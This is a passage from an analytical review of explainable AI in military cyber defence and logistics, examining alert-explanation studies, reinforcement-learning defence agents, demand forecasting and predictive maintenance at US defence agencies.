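|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 33.66 | 9 |
| Switching to its verdict | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 19.14 | 5 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11.01 | 1 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 38.26 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 9.09 | 10 |

The group without explanations scored below 0.70, the score its members would have got by accepting every verdict. The dashboard group beat 0.70 by less than one alert in 20, which could easily be chance with 19 people. The chat group beat it by a fifth of an alert.

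If each participant simply accepted or rejected each verdict, the averages also show roughly where the explanations helped. Without explanations, people accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and rejected 1.8 of the six wrong ones. With either interface they accepted 13.0 correct verdicts, but they rejected 1.8 wrong ones with the dashboard and only 1.2 with the chat. The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from rejecting fewer correct verdicts, and neither interface helped people catch more of the detector's errors.

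This limits how far the study's findings apply to a busy security centre. Making people more likely to accept the system's verdicts raises accuracy when 70 per cent of those verdicts are right. It would lower accuracy in a queue where most alerts are false, unless the explanations also helped people tell true alerts from false ones.

The change in final decisions was smaller than the fall in RSR might suggest. The chat group accepted only about 0.6 more wrong verdicts per person than the group without explanations. Each person's RSR may also be based on very few alerts. In the group without explanations, the standard deviation of RSR was 0.46, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the group's average. Most scores must therefore have been near 0 or 1, as they would be if each came from one or two alerts.

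The significance tests also need to be interpreted with care. *H* is the result of a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and measures how far the groups' rankings differ. For a given difference between groups, *H* grows with the number of scores. The last column of the table estimates *H* from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming one score for each of the 57 participants. The estimate is close to the reported value for accuracy but far below it for the reliance measures. The reported values for agreement and RSR would require more than 200 scores.

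Nguyen and colleagues do not state what they counted as one score. They may have entered several scores for each participant, perhaps one for each batch of alerts. Scores from the same person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent overstates the certainty of a result. With one score per person, *H* has to exceed about 6 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The differences in agreement, RSR and accuracy would probably still be significant, but those in switching and RAIR would not. The finding that explanations reduced self-reliance therefore stands, but the finding that they made people better at accepting good advice is in doubt.

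The participants rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90) and rated the two almost equally for trust. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chat's fluent answers made the software's uncertainty harder to notice. They suggest that when the detector's confidence is low, the interface should make operators match the detector's claim to a trend in the data before they confirm a countermeasure. This would not catch errors that the detector makes with high confidence, and the researchers had included some of these in their test.

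Nguyen and colleagues do not describe their participants as military personnel, and no participant had to decide while a drone was in the air. An operator with less time might rely on the software even more or ignore the explanations altogether.

### Analysts and four styles of explanation

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested people closer to the job. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a security background classified alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. Each participant handled 16 alerts, four with each style of explanation:

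| Style | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The text was quickest to read, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically, as participants in the drone-alert study may have done with the chat. Counterfactuals took more time and effort, but one participant called them the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. The combined display did best, though its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

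At 17,000 alerts a week, the work would take 79 hours with the text and 100 hours with the counterfactuals. A centre could reserve the counterfactuals for alerts that would lead to a disruptive response, such as cutting off a server. Rajhans similarly recommends a quick summary for every alert and more detail for those who ask.

The study cannot show that explanations are better than none, because every participant saw some form of explanation. Rajhans does not report how often the software's recommendations were right, so readers cannot compare the results with those from accepting every recommendation. Each percentage is based on 96 judgements, and the best and worst explanation styles differ by about 17 judgements. Rajhans calls the trust ratings "trust calibration", but a higher score means more trust, whether or not the software deserved it. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which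 sells security software, and describes the design advice as preliminary.

The two studies agree that the style of an explanation affects how people use it, and that fluent text carries a risk. Neither tested quick access to the duty roster and similar records, which may be the tool an analyst needs most.

### How an automated defender learns to act

Many automated defenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in a simulated network and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions leading to a higher total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action in any situation the agent observes.

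Researchers often train such agents in CybORG, a simulator used for a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges. The first two involved a small company network, and according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the third involved a network of drones. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge's network as that of a manufacturing plant, with user machines, servers and one critical operational server. On each turn the defender can analyse a machine, stop malicious processes, restore the machine to a clean state or set up a decoy service. The defender loses 0.1 points for each ordinary machine and 1 point for each server on which the attacker has administrator access. It also loses 1 point when it restores a machine and 10 points when the operational server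 is disrupted.

Under these penalties, a single action may make sense only as part of a sequence. Suppose an attacker controls one user machine. Restoring it loses 1 point, while leaving it alone loses 0.1 points a turn, or 0.8 over the next eight turns. If leaving it alone also gives the attacker a 20 per cent chance of reaching and disrupting the operational server, the expected loss rises by 2 points to 2.8, and restoring the machine becomes the better choice. An observer who sees only the restored machine cannot tell whether the agent made a mistake or prevented an attack three moves later.

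### Explaining states, actions and strategy

An explanation of such an agent can cover what state of the network the agent registered, for instance that it had marked a clean server as compromised. It can also cover why the agent chose one action over another. A method called reward decomposition shows this by splitting each action's expected penalty into parts. Restoring a server might have an expected penalty of 1.6 points, 1.0 for lost service and 0.6 for later attacks, while removing the malicious process might have an expected penalty of 2.9, all for later attacks. A supervisor who knows that the server is about to handle a mission can see that 1.0 is too low a penalty for losing it.

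Explanations of strategy describe an agent's behaviour over many steps. They might show that the agent tends to give up user machines to protect the operational server. Such explanations are closer to what a handler would learn from working with the system, and they help a supervisor predict what the agent will do next.

Foley and colleagues used explanation to improve the defence itself. They diagrammed the behaviour of the simulator's two scripted attackers and found that their opening moves distinguished them. One attacker already knew the network's layout and went straight for its target, while the other explored. An attacker that scanned two different machines in its first four moves was the explorer. The defence could use this one readable rule to select the right specialist agent to respond. The rule works only while attackers follow the script, and a human attacker who knew it could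 avoid scanning a second machine so early.

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied the agents that came first and third in the second CAGE challenge. They recorded the true state of every machine before and after each action over 9,000 simulated attacks. Both agents usually cleared an intruder within a few turns. But in 65 to 70 per cent of the cases where they restored a machine, the attacker had only ordinary user access, so the "remove" action, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well without interrupting service. The winning agent used "remove" for about 56 per cent of its actions, but almost none of these removed anything.

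Neither habit was visible from the agents' scores, which were among the best in the competition. On a real base, needless restorations could interrupt work several times a day. However, Claypoole and colleagues judged the actions using information that the agents did not have. An agent that is unsure how much access an attacker has may be right to restore the machine as a precaution. Developers can use the analysis to decide which behaviour to investigate, and a supervisor could learn from it that these agents overreact.

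### Recent proposals and how researchers tested them

*Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) analyses how agents behave during training rather than afterwards. The agents are simulated attackers, which defenders use for practice. The paper distinguishes an agent's strategy, such as when it moves from exploring to exploiting what it has found, from its tactics, such as which actions it comes to prefer. The method can reveal when an attacker repeats worthless connections because they happen to earn reward. It also showed that a common technique for speeding up training can make learning worse in large networks. These findings help developers, but Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with practitioners.

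*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) makes explanations part of the training of an agent that defends against long, multi-stage attacks. For each decision, the software identifies the suspicious files and processes, the most important moments, and the features behind the chosen response. Training then rewards the agent for relying on features that match this evidence. The share of attacks that the agent stopped before a critical stage rose from 84.7 to 89.6 per cent.

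Phan and Bauschert also report better scores for the explanations. Explanation confidence rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but this result is partly circular because their training explicitly rewards that confidence. Faithfulness rose from 0.62 to 0.79, which is better evidence because it was measured with a deletion test. They note that analysts need to validate disruptive actions, but no analyst took part in the evaluation.

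Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limit what the agent may do. Their system learns cause-and-effect relations from past data and turns them into a map of permitted steps, which requires it to gather evidence before taking drastic action. One policy looks for threats and a more cautious one opposes intervention. A score combines the quality of the explanation, the strength of the evidence and the agreement between the two policies, and cases with low scores go to a person. Zhang and colleagues report that the score closely follows the strength of the evidence and the agreement between policies, which is to be expected because the score includes both.

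In tests on recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, the system caught 96.1 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.8 per cent, and 99.7 per cent of its alerts were real. These three figures are consistent only if attacks made up roughly 86 per cent of the test data. On the base's network, where 20 connections in 100,000 are attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce 19 real alerts and about 1,800 false ones for every 100,000 connections, so only 1 per cent of alerts would be real. A buyer needs to know what share of the test data consisted of attacks before relying on a figure like the 99.7 per cent.

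Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, let operators change an agent's priorities without retraining it. They mix the trained policy with a second one that favours a goal such as keeping services available:

$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

Here *π* stands for a policy, and *α* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of the operator's goal. For example, the trained policy might give a 70 per cent chance of restoring a server, 20 per cent of removing the malicious process and 10 per cent of monitoring it, while the policy that favours availability gives 10, 60 and 30 per cent. With *α* at 0.6, the chances become 34, 44 and 22 per cent, so removing the process becomes the most likely action. An adaptive version switches between the two policies as the attack develops.

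In simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, this improved the chosen goals while largely preserving the defence. The method gives a commander some control over an opaque agent without explaining the agent's decisions. But each change of *α* changes how the agent behaves, so a supervisor who has learned to predict it at one setting may not be able to do so at another.

| Work | What it offers | Tested on |
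|---|---|---|
| Claypoole and colleagues | Analysis of finished defenders | Simulation |
| Goel and colleagues | Analysis of attackers during training | Simulation |
| Phan and Bauschert | Explanations that shape training | Test network with automated attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Limits on actions and referral to a person | Recorded traffic |
| Mujtaba and colleagues | Adjustable priorities | Simulation |

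None of these evaluations measured whether a person made better decisions.

### Forecasts for human defenders

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers from software and IT services each played 40 rounds defending a network against an AI attacker. In each round, the player chose one of six points to protect while the attacker chose one to target. All the players saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. Half also saw probabilities, calculated partly from a model of the attacker, for how the attack might move through the network. The game did not recommend a move.

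These probabilities are forecasts and give no reasons, so the experiment is relevant to the claim that predictability matters more than explanation. Overall, players with the forecasts did not protect reliably more data than players without them. In the last ten rounds they scored 0.015 higher on a scale with a maximum of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment could have missed a real benefit. The attacker moved largely at random in the early rounds, so there was little to forecast. At most one of the six points could fall in each round, so even the worst play would score 0.83 if all six held equal amounts of data. With 40 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a fairly large effect. The players also chose which version to join, so the groups may have differed from the start. Aref and colleagues present the result as a reason to look beyond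 average scores. In both versions, players were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure, a habit the automated defenders did not show.

Players may need training before forecasts help them. A player who sees "0.3" beside a line on a diagram has to work out what it means for her next move, and 40 rounds may be too few to learn this. The result suggests that displaying a prediction is not enough, but it does not refute the case for predictability, which is based on months of experience with a system.

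### The cost of a wrong shutdown

A military network supports missions, so a wrong response can do as much damage as an attack. Suppose the analyst's suspicious laptop loads flight plans onto aircraft. If *p* is the chance of an intrusion, *H* the harm from leaving an intruder connected and *D* the harm from cutting off an innocent laptop, then cutting it off is worthwhile only when

$$pH>(1-p)D$$

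At the 1.9 per cent chance from the earlier example, *H* has to be more than 52 times *D*. That may be true on a quiet night, but an hour before take-off *D* may be so large that the analyst should watch the laptop and prepare a replacement instead. She cannot learn this from an explanation of the detector's score, and an automated defender cannot make the adjustment unless somebody has given it the flight schedule.

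The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, includes automated cyber defence among its use cases. It warns that a system may miss some attacks and mistake harmless behaviour for hostile action. It also covers responses outside a force's own network, such as flooding the server an attack seems to come from. The attacker may have taken over that server from a civilian organisation, and the response could damage a power plant or life-support systems. The working group notes that an operator can usually add context to the system's decisions, and must also ensure that the network's owner has agreed to any response outside the network.

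That advice assumes the operator has time to act. In the UK, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory leads the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which aims to build military systems that defend and repair themselves. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) reports that the programme expects attacks to become too fast and too numerous for people to manage alone within 10 to 15 years. Rajhans's participants needed about 19 seconds to judge one alert. An automated defender that acts once a second would take about 19 actions in that time, so an explanation of the first action could be out of date before the operator had finished assessing it.

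A force could divide responses by how easily it can undo them. The software might block a single login immediately and let the analyst reverse it later, but wait for approval before shutting down a server that a mission depends on. The analyst would then have the explanation available for the decisions that still need a person. But waiting for approval gives a fast attacker more time, and the most important servers are also the most likely targets.

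### Explanation in the UK programme

By October 2023 the programme had run more than 60 research tasks, several of them on explainable AI. One team built displays for cooperating defence agents. It found that analysts need a step-by-step view of the agents' actions during an incident and a post-mortem view afterwards, which lets them replay the incident and ask why an agent acted. User evaluations showed that analysts also needed to see the context and the remedial actions. The team warned against confusing a good explanation with a good agent, since a clear account of a poor decision may still impress people.

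Another team tried to identify malicious insiders with a model that combines a neural network with readable logic. Users could question the model about individual cases and rules, but it classified insiders poorly. This is some evidence against the hope that readable models will match opaque ones on login records and similar data. The team attributed the failure partly to how closely malicious insiders resemble ordinary users, which would make the task hard for any model.

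In a third project, researchers trained a neural network to predict an attacker's goals. It identified the targeted user more accurately than the exact machine. Analysts could use such forecasts to decide which accounts to watch, though the experiment by Aref and colleagues is a reason to test whether the forecasts help them.

The programme also examined how explanations might help an enemy. Someone who can query a system and read its explanations may be able to reconstruct some of its training data, which could reveal how a military network normally operates. One team tested defences that disguise the features or add false ones, and the best combination increased the error in the reconstructed data by about 33 per cent on average. These defences may also make the explanations less faithful for the analyst, so a force may prefer to restrict who can see the explanations.

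### An enemy who adapts

Attackers can also exploit predictable defences. Zhang and colleagues describe intruders who tamper with monitoring data so that automated defences overreact. An enemy who learned that an agent restores a server at the first sign of intrusion could take the server offline by triggering that response repeatedly. A supervisor who knew that the agent overreacts could notice the pattern. She would need to recognise that the restorations helped the attacker, and a list of the features behind each one would not show this.

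Simulated attackers give agents little preparation for such opponents. The attackers in the second CAGE challenge followed fixed rules, and Claypoole and colleagues point out that the network was small and that each side could take only one action per turn. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) notes that about a third of attempts to transfer agents from CybORG's simulation to a more realistic network of virtual machines had failed. Agents have improved since then, but a supervisor who learned to predict one in simulation would still have to check that it behaves the same way on her own network.

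Testing therefore has to continue after a force buys the system. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) describes a six-phase method that the company developed for the UK programme and tried on agents trained by another organisation. Testers identify the main risks, gather evidence about them, and repeat the process as the agent changes. A commander could learn from this method in which conditions an agent has proved safe. To account for an adaptive enemy, the testers would have to include people who study the agent and try to provoke it into shutting down the wrong machine.

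## Supply chains: forecasts, spare parts and maintenance

Planners and mechanics usually have time to read an explanation, and they can be reluctant to use an output that lacks one. But a better explanation does not make up for the sparse data they work with, or change the rules that can stop them from acting on a forecast they believe.

### Three tasks and who acts on them

A demand forecast estimates how many units of a part customers will order in a coming period. Bella (2026), in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, describes the process at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies US forces with most of their consumable items, from clothing to repair parts. Demand planners predict the orders, supply planners try to have the right stock in the right place, and acquisition staff buy it. Flying units need a similar forecast when they deploy. The US Air Force sends them with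 packages of spares meant to last 30 days, and RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* evaluates how AI could choose the contents. An explanation of that choice is most useful before the unit leaves, when staff can still change what is in the package.

Failure prediction estimates when a particular component will break. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, uses the example of a tyre to compare three approaches to maintenance. Under reactive maintenance, the crew waits for the tyre to burst. Under preventive maintenance, they might replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. Under predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and past data to decide when to replace it, sometimes with AI and sometimes with simpler statistics. According to Aviation Week's *USAF’s Big Data Approach To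 Logistics And Predictive Maintenance*, the Air Force wants these predictions to help maintainers schedule work, logisticians find parts sooner, and commanders make faster decisions.

Supplier screening flags companies that may sell counterfeit, substandard or overpriced parts. Contracting staff can then check a company before buying from it, and investigators can look for fraud.

### Why military demand is hard to forecast

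Bella reports that 80 per cent of DLA's five million items average zero orders a year, which leaves a model very little to learn from. Suppose units need a certain valve once every four years on average. If orders arrive at random, there is a 29 per cent chance that a five-year history contains no orders for it. The software will then forecast zero and correctly show the absence of orders as the explanation. It would show the same explanation for a valve that no unit still uses, so the planner cannot tell from the explanation whether the valve is still needed.

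Long lead times make mistakes hard to correct. Vendors take more than six months to deliver 70 per cent of the items DLA stocks. Suppose a base normally uses two actuators a year, and a new one takes nine months to arrive. On average it will use *m* = 1.5 during the wait. If orders arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance that a stock of *s* actuators will be enough is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{s}\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}$$

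A stock of three actuators is enough 93 per cent of the time. If a sudden deployment triples the flying, and wear increases in proportion, *m* rises to 4.5 and the chance that three will be enough falls to 34 per cent. When the extra orders show up in the data, new actuators will still take nine months to arrive.

A planner who had known about the deployment nine months earlier could have bought more. But commanders often keep such plans secret, so the forecasting software may lack the most important fact. DLA's current methods each rely on a single variable, such as past demand. Bella wants to add maintenance schedules and units' planned employment. Under rules like the UK's, a model trained on secret plans would become secret too, and fewer planners could use it. Schraagen notes that legal limits on collecting data, and the complexity of military situations, can leave forces short of data,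 though they may need it more than an online retailer does.

The orders DLA sees can also differ from what units use. In Bella's example, the Army uses ten items a week but orders 130 at once every quarter, so DLA sees four peaks a year even though demand is steady. Planners call this the bullwhip effect, because variation grows as orders pass up the supply chain. The Army now shares its consumption data for Bradley fighting vehicle parts. In simulations, using the data raised forecast accuracy by 8 per cent for fast-moving items, but forecasts did not improve for almost 80 per cent of items.

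By its own measures, DLA plans about 60 per cent of items adequately, buys too much of 20 per cent and too little of the other 20. Simply repeating past demand, a method that anyone can follow, is 50 per cent accurate, three points better than the forecast DLA publishes. A 2019 experiment with machine learning improved average accuracy by 3.5 per cent in simulation on 50,000 items, and DLA revived the project in July 2025.

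### A gearbox with a faulty sensor

An invented case shows how an explanation can change a maintenance decision. A model gives a helicopter gearbox a 0.30 chance of failing before its next overhaul. A failure would cost 100, in whatever unit the squadron uses, and early replacement costs 20. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 30, and replacement pays. In general, if *p* is the chance of failure, *F* the cost of a failure and *R* the cost of early replacement, the squadron should replace the gearbox when

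$$pF>R$$

With these costs, it should do so whenever *p* is above 0.20.

The maintenance chief sees from the feature attribution that one vibration sensor accounts for most of the score. She inspects the sensor and finds a loose connector. Without that reading, the model gives a 0.12 chance of failure, so waiting costs 12 on average, while replacement still costs 20. She keeps the gearbox, which saves the squadron 8 on average.

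The attribution showed her where to look, but it would have been the same if vibration really had been destroying the gearbox. Suppose she had no time to inspect the sensor and thought there was a chance *q* that it was faulty. Waiting would cost 12*q* + 30(1 − *q*) on average, which is below the 20 for replacing the gearbox only if *q* is above 0.56. At even odds, waiting costs 21 on average. If she could inspect the sensor first, she would wait if it was faulty, at a cost of 12, and replace the gearbox if it wasn't, at a cost of 20. At the same odds the average is 16, so the inspection is worth making if it costs less than 4.

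The same explanation would not have changed the decision if the score without the sensor had been 0.24, because replacement would still have been worthwhile. Explanations are most valuable when the score is close to the threshold for acting, or when one doubtful input accounts for much of the score.

The costs may also need explaining. Suppose the squadron replaces ten gearboxes that each have a real 0.30 chance of failure. Replacing all ten costs 200, while waiting costs 300 on average. But about seven of them would have lasted, so a mechanic who strips them down will find mostly sound parts and may decide that the software is useless. To see why she should remove a gearbox that will probably last, she needs to know how the two costs compare, which a list of sensor readings does not show.

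### A sound explanation and a missing fact

Now suppose the chief has repaired the sensor and the score is 0.12. The software recommends waiting, and its explanation correctly lists normal vibration, clean oil and few flying hours. But the squadron's planner knows that the helicopter leaves on Thursday for an island with no workshop. If the gearbox fails there, flying in a new one with a repair team will cost 300 in total. Waiting therefore costs 36 on average, even if the helicopter flies no more than usual, so he should have the gearbox replaced.

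As in Shinghal's evacuation example, an accurate explanation leaves out information the model lacks, but a list of the model's assumptions could help. If the screen showed that the forecast assumes normal flying from the home base and a failure cost of 100, he could see at once which assumptions were wrong.

A secret deployment creates a second difficulty, because the planner may not be able to enter it in the software or tell the mechanics why he wants a healthy gearbox changed. Anyone who later reviews the maintenance log will find an override without a reason and may count it as an error. Forces that want to learn from overrides need to record such reasons where only cleared staff can read them.

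### What happens when people override forecasts

In March 2025 DLA changed 165,000 recorded lead times based on estimates from a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. The model was trained on ten years of purchases, and Bella expects it to reduce the error in lead-time estimates by 32 days. If units use ten of an item a month, a 32-day error means having about 11 too many or too few.

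DLA staff made exceptions to the model's recommendations, after what Bella describes as countless late-night phone calls, until enough people were comfortable with the change. Bella says acceptance was slow because such models are "not easily reverse engineered", which is direct but anecdotal evidence that opacity can delay the adoption of a logistics model. DLA overcame this through conversation, with the modellers teaching the planning team the basics of the model and the planners explaining to senior leaders how the process would change. Studying 165,000 separate explanations would not have been feasible, since it would take 2,750 hours at a minute each.

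Bella does not report how many exceptions staff made or whether they were right. DLA could find out by comparing both sets of lead times with actual deliveries. It already makes a similar comparison for demand. The military services are closer to the user and send DLA their own forecasts, but these improve only 25 per cent of DLA's statistical forecasts.

Researchers have measured overrides more carefully in civilian companies. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and compared the software's forecast and the planner's adjusted one with the actual result. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A likely reason is that planners make large changes when they know something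 specific, such as the loss of a customer, and small ones out of habit. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. DLA's forecasts already run about 15 per cent too high, so it would have reason to question upward changes first.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 per cent overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A similar pattern is plausible for military stock. A planner can probably help most when a new aircraft or a deployment makes past demand a poor guide, and least when overriding the tool for a part that has been in steady demand for years.

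People may also reject a forecast because they have seen the software make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this with civilian experiments in which participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The exceptions at DLA may have had the same effect.

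None of these civilian studies tested whether explanations lead to better overrides. DLA could run a trial in which half the planners see the reasons for each forecast and the other half see only the number, then compare their adjustments with later demand. The trial would need to run for months and concentrate on items with regular orders, because items with no orders would reveal little about either group.

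### Whether maintainers follow the prompts

In 2020, the US Navy began a pilot project on the destroyer USS *Mason* that tested how the crew responded to maintenance prompts. In the first demonstration, the crew did not act on the prompts. Navy officials told GAO that the crew were sceptical partly because the algorithms were incorrect. In the second, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on the prompts more often.

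GAO gives no figures for either demonstration. Because the Navy changed the algorithms and added the coaching at the same time, nobody can tell which mattered more. The crew's first reaction was at least partly reasonable, since some of the software was wrong. Acting on more prompts is an improvement only if the new prompts were correct, so the Navy would have to check them against what the crew found when they opened the equipment.

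Officials from all four services said that maintainers sometimes doubt predictions. Overworked staff hesitate to work on something that has not broken yet, largely because they lack time. Maintainers at one site said that documenting predictive work separately took them away from more urgent jobs. Staff also hesitate to change a preventive schedule "without understanding why". Wanting an explanation is most reasonable where the software suggests doing less maintenance, because wrongly skipping an inspection of a safety-critical component may cause the loss of an aircraft, while following a false alarm wastes a part.

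Some outputs are useful because they point a mechanic to the fault. Maintainers could not find a shorted wire in a B-1 bomber until a contractor's analysis located it, which may have saved hundreds of hours. On an Apache helicopter, sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours, and an Army commander said the warning may have saved two lives. Mechanics could check both findings on the aircraft, even if they did not understand the analysis.

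Vague instructions were already causing trouble long before modern machine learning. Schraagen describes a 1987 study in which technicians diagnosed faults with an expert system, a program built from hand-written rules. The program's instructions were incomplete, so the technicians had to infer what it was meant to do and correct it when it went wrong.

### Unreliable records

A faithful explanation can repeat an error in the data. Army officials told GAO that pilots often round up their flying hours to meet training requirements, and Navy and Marine Corps maintainers raised the same concern. If crews log every 1.6-hour flight as two hours, a component with 160 actual flying hours appears to have 200. Software may then recommend an overhaul and correctly show that it relied on the 200 hours. The mechanic will see a sensible reason and replace the part too soon.

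Predictive maintenance can also make its own records less useful. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense’s Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the services had no standard way to mark parts removed because of a forecast. If mechanics remove sound bearings early and log them the same way as broken ones, the next version of the model may predict that bearings fail at that age and recommend removing them even earlier. Early removal also makes it harder to judge the model, because nobody finds out how long the part would have lasted. Depots can partly solve this by testing the removed parts for wear.

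More sensors do not automatically solve these problems. The Navy increased some readings from once an hour to once a second, but ships have limited bandwidth for sending the data ashore for analysis. The Army did not have enough of the portable computers that units use to copy data from vehicles and aircraft.

*An Analysis of Barriers Preventing the Widespread Adoption of Predictive and Prescriptive Maintenance*, which covers aviation generally, identifies five main barriers from discussions with experts: the complexity of prediction, safety validation and regulation, cost, the difficulty of measuring benefits and informing decisions, and problems with data. Poor explanation could contribute to the difficulties with validation and informing decisions, but the paper does not list it as a separate barrier.

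### Rules that leave no room to act

A maintainer who understands and believes a forecast may still be unable to act on it. US units generally have to hand in a broken part before they receive a new one, because depots repair expensive components for reuse. A part that is forecast to fail next month still works, so it does not meet this requirement. Air Force and Navy officials arranged exceptions for their pilot projects, and the Air Force has been working with the other services on rules that would let units order parts before they need them.

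Even with an exception, there may be no spare. The Air Force chose certain components of the KC-135, a refuelling aircraft, for predictive maintenance because it had enough of them in stock. After three years none were left, and the office that runs the Air Force's predictive maintenance had no authority to increase the supply. In the gearbox case, a squadron that believed the 0.30 score but had no spare would be worse off by 10 on average than if it could replace the gearbox, however good the explanation.

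The services use recorded maintenance hours to decide how many maintainers a unit needs, so a unit that saves time may lose people. In 2018 an Army unit in Hawaii saved 6,100 hours in a year by adjusting routine tasks such as oil changes. The Army temporarily exempted it from staffing cuts so that its maintainers could do other work. Without such an exemption, maintainers could have a good reason to ignore time-saving advice even when they fully understand it.

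The GAO audit lists missing explanations as one cause of reluctance, alongside wrong algorithms, overwork, shortages and purchasing rules. GAO did not measure how much each contributed, so the audit does not support blaming missing explanations for most of the slow progress. The causes can also reinforce one another. For example, a crew that repeatedly follows prompts and finds no spare part will have little interest in the reasons for the next prompt.

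### Suppliers flagged as risky

Explanations may matter more in supplier screening, because the reason for a flag determines what someone should do about it. If the price looks too high, the contracting officer can ask for cost data. If the parts look counterfeit, a laboratory can test them. If the company seems to have lied about where it makes them, the case belongs with investigators. An officer who sees only "high risk" can't tell which of these responses is appropriate.

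Roberts (2025), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk*, reports that DLA's models have analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 of them, or 44 per cent, as potentially high risk. Spending two hours on each flagged vendor would take staff 38,000 hours, or about 21 years of one person's work. Staff therefore have to choose which flags to pursue, and it would help them to know why the models flagged each vendor.

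Information from the models triggered one investigation that ended in a guilty plea. The supplier had certified parts for US weapons as American-made but had them manufactured in Turkey. A flag can therefore help uncover fraud, but in this case investigators established the fraud themselves. Roberts does not report how many of the 19,000 flags proved correct.

Wrongly rejecting a supplier can also be harmful. Roberts cites GAO's finding that more than 90 per cent of the strategic materials in shortfall in 2023 had one domestic supplier or none. A buyer whose only supplier is flagged cannot simply go elsewhere, so she needs to know whether she can manage the problem, for instance by inspecting every delivery.

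Roberts describes a possible future tool that would list high-risk technology suppliers by part, explain each flag, and update the list daily. The explanations would have to be specific enough to check. For example, a statement that the vendor charged four times the average price for the same bolt would help more than "unusual pricing." As with intrusion rules, DLA would have to withhold the explanations from suppliers who might use them to avoid being flagged.

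### Military programmes in 2026

*AI to boost efficiency, optimize logistics support* (Reece, 2025) reports that DLA had more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use by March 2025. The Air Force's main maintenance tool is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, or PANDA, whose algorithms analyse aircraft sensor data to detect components that are deteriorating or about to fail (U.S. Air Force, *PANDA*). The Air Force has made PANDA its official system of record for predictive maintenance, according to *Rapid Sustainment Office's Condition Based Maintenance Plus artificial intelligence toolkit* (Hardin). *Air Force $450M AI Contract* (Quantum Zeitgeist) reports a contract expansion that could extend the supplier's work to October 2029.

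C3 AI (2023) claims that PANDA actively monitors more than 1,000 components, and reports 92 per cent accuracy for the alerts that someone scored. That is far above the 20 per cent needed to justify replacement in the gearbox example. But the figure leaves out alerts that nobody scored and failures that produced no alert, and it comes from the company that sells PANDA. C3 AI also says that a lack of data rights in the Air Force's older tools "hindered trust and adoption", so trust and adoption depended on data ownership as well as the quality of the predictions.

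By 2022 the Army had fitted all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters with predictive maintenance technology and given units dashboards that show specific prompts. But it did not regularly replace parts or postpone preventive work in response to these prompts, and some officials still considered the approach somewhat experimental. The Inspector General also found that no weapon system across the US military had fully adopted predictive maintenance. In May 2024 the Army expected its first formally funded predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027.

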